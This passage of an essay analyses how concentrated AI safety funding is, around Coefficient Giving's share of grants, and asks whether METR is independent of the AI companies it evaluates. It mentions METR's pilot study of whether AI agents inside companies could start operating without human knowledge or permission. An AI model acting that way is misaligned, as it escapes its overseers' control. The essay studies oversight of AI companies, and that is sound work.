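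Even the traced money mostly didn't pay for work done in 2025. The five organizations' grants total $112.3 million. FAR.AI's larger grant started in September and runs for three years, so only about $3.2 million of it was for 2025. If BlueDot's grant began between January and July, Redwood's covers one or two years from November, and Epoch's and GovAI's were entirely for 2025, then between $28 million and $35 million of the total, less than a third, supported work in that year.

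The records can't be used to calculate Coefficient's share of grantees' income, the last step in the invented example. That would require the 2025 income of everyone Coefficient funded and of the organizations it didn't fund. The published figures for these five mix income, spending, promised money and totals since founding, so adding them up would repeat the problem with the Weiss-Blatt map.

### Which figures to use

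Donor totals are better for questions about the field's money as a whole. If Coefficient had halved its giving in 2025, the eight funders' total would have fallen by about $205 million, or 36%. Grantees' accounts couldn't have given that estimate until long afterwards, and they would have left out grants to individuals. Donor totals are also the only practical way to track growth from year to year, as long as the list of donors and the definition of AI safety stay the same.

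Grantees' accounts are better for working out who would bear such a cut. An organization with a large reserve or a long grant could continue for years, while one whose grant was about to end might have to lay off staff within months. Donor totals don't show this difference. The accounts also show whether fees or small donors could replace some of the lost money.

An analyst needs both donor totals and grantees' accounts to find out whether new funders are making the field less concentrated. Donor totals would show how much the new funders give, and grantees' accounts would show whether that money goes to organizations that already rely on Coefficient.

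Better records would remove some of the disagreement. A complete database would list every grant once, include small gifts, and mark each pledge as paid or unpaid. It would exclude course fees and investment returns, which don't come from donors, so a funder's share of donations would still differ from its share of income. Weighting by dollars would still give a different result from counting organizations. People would still disagree about which grants count as AI safety and whether the payer or the adviser is the funder, and they would have to decide when to count a multi-year grant.

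## What does a large share from one funder say about independence?

People usually look up a top-funder share to judge how badly the organization would suffer if its largest funder left, or how far that funder can steer it. The share is relevant to both questions but isn't enough to answer either, since two organizations with the same share can differ greatly in both respects.

### If the funder left

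Suppose two groups each raise and spend $5 million a year, with 60% of the money coming from one foundation. The first has $10 million in savings and knows other donors who would replace half of the foundation's money. The second has $1.25 million in savings and knows no one who would replace any of it. If the foundation stops paying, the first group is short by $1.5 million a year and can keep spending at the same rate for more than six years. The second is short by $3 million a year and runs out of money in five months.

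More generally, take an organization that spends as much as it earns and has reserves worth m months of spending. If it loses a share s of its income and other donors replace a fraction r of the loss, its reserves last

m / (s × (1 − r)) months

| Top-funder share | Reserves | Lost income that others replace | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 months | Half | 80 months |
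| 60% | 3 months | None | 5 months |
| 30% | 1 month | None | 3.3 months |

The organization in the last row doesn't depend on a single funder by the usual threshold, yet it would be the first to close.

The formula needs two numbers that are harder to find than the share. Reserves on a balance sheet can include promised grants that haven't arrived and money that a donor has restricted to one project. Who gave the reserves doesn't matter if the group can spend them freely. Redwood, for example, covered most of its 2024 spending with money it had received earlier from a funder that gave it nothing that year.

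If a large funder leaves, any estimate of the fraction of its money that other donors would replace is mostly guesswork. Other donors may step in, or they may take the departure as a sign that something is wrong with the group. They may also have lost money in the same market fall as the funder who left. Some may rely on that funder's judgment. Coefficient Giving, for example, advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety.

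In practice, most organizations would cut their spending long before the money ran out. A funder may also ease its departure with an exit grant, as Open Philanthropy did for the Center for AI Safety.

### How a funder can steer a grantee

A funder's leverage comes mainly from funding decisions it has yet to make. A foundation that has paid for three years in advance, without conditions, can't take the money back if it dislikes the group's next report. A foundation that provides 30% of a group's income and decides every December whether to renew can respond to work it dislikes by ending its support. The first foundation may have the higher top-funder share but less leverage, at least until its grant is about to end. Restrictions also matter, because a small grant for one project can change what a group works on more than a large grant for general support.

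In policy work, a funder's identity can matter as much as how much it gives. According to Coefficient's 2025 appeal for more funders, right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A policy group that gets only 20% of its income from a donor could still lose its audience because of who that donor is.

A dominant funder also influences which organizations exist, and this influence can't be measured from grantees' accounts. Coefficient's share of a rejected applicant's income is zero, and an applicant that closes drops out of the sample. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a postmortem by the founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project that Coefficient had declined to fund. The founder described a field with "effectively one big funder". Good Ventures also influences which groups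 get funding. Coefficient says that the foundation sometimes passes on opportunities Coefficient considers outstanding, and that some conservative groups working on AI policy might not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

Influence is also hard to detect in what a grantee publishes. The same essay discusses SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, is also an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, which could reflect Tallinn's influence, or Anthropic may have better safety practices than its competitors. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, which suggests independence. Neither fact is strong evidence, because nobody knows what the ratings would have been with a different funder.

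### What a cap on one funder's share does

Some organizations try to protect themselves by limiting how much they take from any one funder. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want such a limit, which can create what Coefficient calls an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor leads to about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

Suppose a group wants to spend $10 million a year and Coefficient would pay for all of it, but the group won't take more than half of its income from Coefficient. If other donors give $3 million, the group can accept $3 million from Coefficient, for a total of $6 million. If another donor then gives $1 million, the group can accept another $1 million from Coefficient, and its income rises to $8 million. This continues until other donors give $5 million and the group reaches $10 million. After that, each extra dollar from other donors replaces one of Coefficient's.

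The match is implicit because nobody has promised it, though Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. The group receives the second dollar either way, but it is new money for the field only if Coefficient would otherwise not have spent it on AI safety. If Coefficient would have given it to another AI safety group, the outside donor has moved a dollar from that group to this one.

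While the cap limits Coefficient's funding, its share stays at 50% even if the group's income changes, so the share provides little information. It can overstate or understate Coefficient's influence.

A large share from one funder can hide how much the other donors matter. If a group has an income of $8 million, a donor who gives $1 million supplies 12.5% of it. If that donor leaves, the group also has to turn down $1 million from Coefficient, so it loses $2 million in total, a quarter of its income.

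But a steady 50% can also understate Coefficient's influence. Some of the other donors may give only because their money unlocks more from Coefficient, and would leave if Coefficient did. Others may be donors Coefficient advises. If all the other donors are, Coefficient's share rises from 50% to 100% when the analyst includes their gifts. Coefficient may also be the only funder able to fill a sudden gap, in which case the group would have to exceed its cap on Coefficient's share or cut staff.

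A cap at half can also make counts of dependent organizations misleading, because an organization usually counts as dependent only if one funder provides more than half of its income. If every group in a field got exactly half of its income from the same funder, none would count as dependent, even though that funder supplied half of the field's money.

In 2017, Coefficient aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, but by 2020 MIRI expected it to cover roughly 60%.

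### Why every organization can't have a cap

A cap that works for one organization may be impossible for all of them together. Suppose no organization takes more than a fraction c of its income from funder A. A's share of the whole field's income, D, is the average of its shares of the organizations' incomes, weighted by their size. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so

D = Σ w_j s_j ≤ Σ w_j c = c

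If A supplies 72% of the organizations' combined income, at least one of them must get 72% or more of its income from A. A's share of the combined income will fall only if the organizations raise more money from other sources or A gives less.

A universal cap would also reduce total giving. If no recipient could get more than half its money from one funder, no funder could give more than all the others together. On Manifund's figures for 2025, the listed funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million, so $252 million of Coefficient's $409 million would have gone unspent, and total giving would have fallen by 45%. On the forecasts for 2026, the others give $850 million and Coefficient $1 billion, so only $150 million would go unspent. Both calculations assume the best case, in which the other donors support the same groups as Coefficient in the right proportions. Fees and unlisted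 gifts would raise the limit in both years.

Effective altruists debated this in late 2024, two years after the collapse of FTX left many of them wanting more varied funding. One side estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 90% of the movement's money in 2023, $691 million out of $778 million, and concluded that most of the movement's organizations couldn't have diverse donors. It argued that a group that got half its money from Open Philanthropy could become independent of it by halving its spending, but would then do less good. It proposed looking for new donors over the long term, spending somewhat less, charging for some services, and otherwise accepting the concentration.

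The estimate covers all the movement's causes, not just AI safety, and it depends on which funding is counted in the total. It leaves out $318 million from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, because much of that money came from people outside the movement. Including it would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 63%, or to somewhat above 63% if some of GiveWell's money came from Open Philanthropy.

The inference from a funder's share of total dollars to how many organizations depend on it is weaker. Suppose one organization has an income of $78 million, all from funder A, and 22 others have $1 million each, half of it from A. A supplies $89 million of the $100 million total, but only one of the 23 organizations gets more than half of its income from A. The argument's supporters partly recognized this when they noted that small groups could diversify without changing the average much.

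Several people replied that the other money was not fixed. One argued that people who don't consider themselves effective altruists, and don't appear in the movement's totals, fund many of the same causes. Another argued that many organizations had never seriously tried to raise money outside the movement. Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support and still raised more than $1.1 million in a month. Someone else guessed, with wide error bars, that Anthropic's founders and early employees might have at least $1 billion set aside for such projects. The response to the first point was that one more funder the size of SFF would only lower the 90% to about 85%. That is correct, but $1 billion would have lowered it far more, and Anthropic's stock market listing has since made the $1 billion guess look cautious.

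New donors may also bring their own wishes. If an organization replaces half of a sympathetic funder's money with gifts from people who want something different, its top-funder share falls, but it may face more pressure to change its work.

### METR's money

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and its work is only useful if people trust its judgment of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That makes it the hardest test of what one funder's share of an organization's funding can show about independence.

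METR's 2024 tax return, as ProPublica summarizes it, shows revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from donations, and spending of $8.2 million. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. The net assets exactly equal the year's surplus, so this was probably METR's first return as a separate charity.

METR's plans have since grown. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

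The largest source behind the 2024 figure was probably the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million. That is more than METR's total revenue for 2024, so some of the money must belong to other years. If METR recorded at least 40% of it ($6.8 million) in 2024, the Audacious Project supplied at least half of METR's income that year. But the initiative is a collaboration between donors, so METR could have depended on it without depending on any one person's money.

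METR says its supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has also received money through Longview's pooled funds and SFF's recommendations, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. The list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't calculate the top funder's share for 2025 or 2026.

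METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. One financial objection is that METR accepts tokens, the main product that AI companies sell. Gyges allows that refusing cash but accepting tokens worth millions of dollars may be ethically reasonable, but doesn't consider it independence.

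The other objection concerns indirect funding. Gyges writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at RAND, the research organization, and that Coefficient had funded that program. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the $10 million would end up at METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

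METR doesn't name RAND or Coefficient among its supporters, though its list isn't complete. If Gyges is right about the grant, RAND is the legal payer and Good Ventures is probably the main source of the money. The grant alone doesn't make METR dependent on either of them over a longer period. If the $10 million arrived after 2024 and the same funders gave nothing else, their share would be at most 42% of METR's 2024 revenue and the grant combined.

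This chain does not by itself show that Anthropic has any influence. Most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune, and an investor in Anthropic could want a strict evaluator as easily as a lenient one. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticizes these ties but found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. It objects that no mechanism exists to ensure that it doesn't.

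The tokens are a subsidy that the usual accounts may not capture, just as a tax return leaves out free office space. If one company's tokens had been worth $3 million in 2024, they would have made up 18% of METR's income, counting the tokens. That company would have been METR's majority funder only if its tokens had been worth more than $13.6 million. These values assume that METR would otherwise have paid full price, but it might have run fewer experiments instead.

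### Access that money can't replace

METR could buy tokens for public models if it raised enough money. But only a company can give METR access to its own unreleased models or internal records, so for that access, the fraction that others could replace in the formula above is zero.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with diversifying its donors but argues that its dependence has shifted from donors to the companies whose models it tests. Companies give METR access voluntarily and may not invite back an evaluator that is too critical. Gyges makes the same point about Anthropic, which could remove METR, and adds that METR's staff have friends at the company.

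METR concedes much of this. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how access affects its work. The report is a pilot study of whether AI agents inside companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

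Each company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. The companies could also have their non-public information redacted or anonymized, and METR set a relatively high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies shaped these choices.

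The same report contains the best evidence in METR's defense. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. In the pilot, the companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR stands by its conclusions and published the limits of the process. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to disclose those limits, although disclosing a weakness doesn't remove it. People at METR had earlier tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees AI companies.

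In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this test, apart from the tokens. It's harder to say what operational independence means for a group that needs the company's cooperation to assess it.

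An early result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and did so by listing important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

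None of this appears in METR's income, and the case of the consulting company Accenture shows how misleading income figures could be. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026 and pays it directly for the work, which it does not do with METR. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, which is more than $60 billion. By that measure Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, even though it is evaluating its own client.

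Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. If companies paid into a common pool and an independent board chose the evaluators, an evaluator might get all its income from that pool. Its top-funder share would be 100%, but no company could cut off the evaluator's money because it disliked a report.
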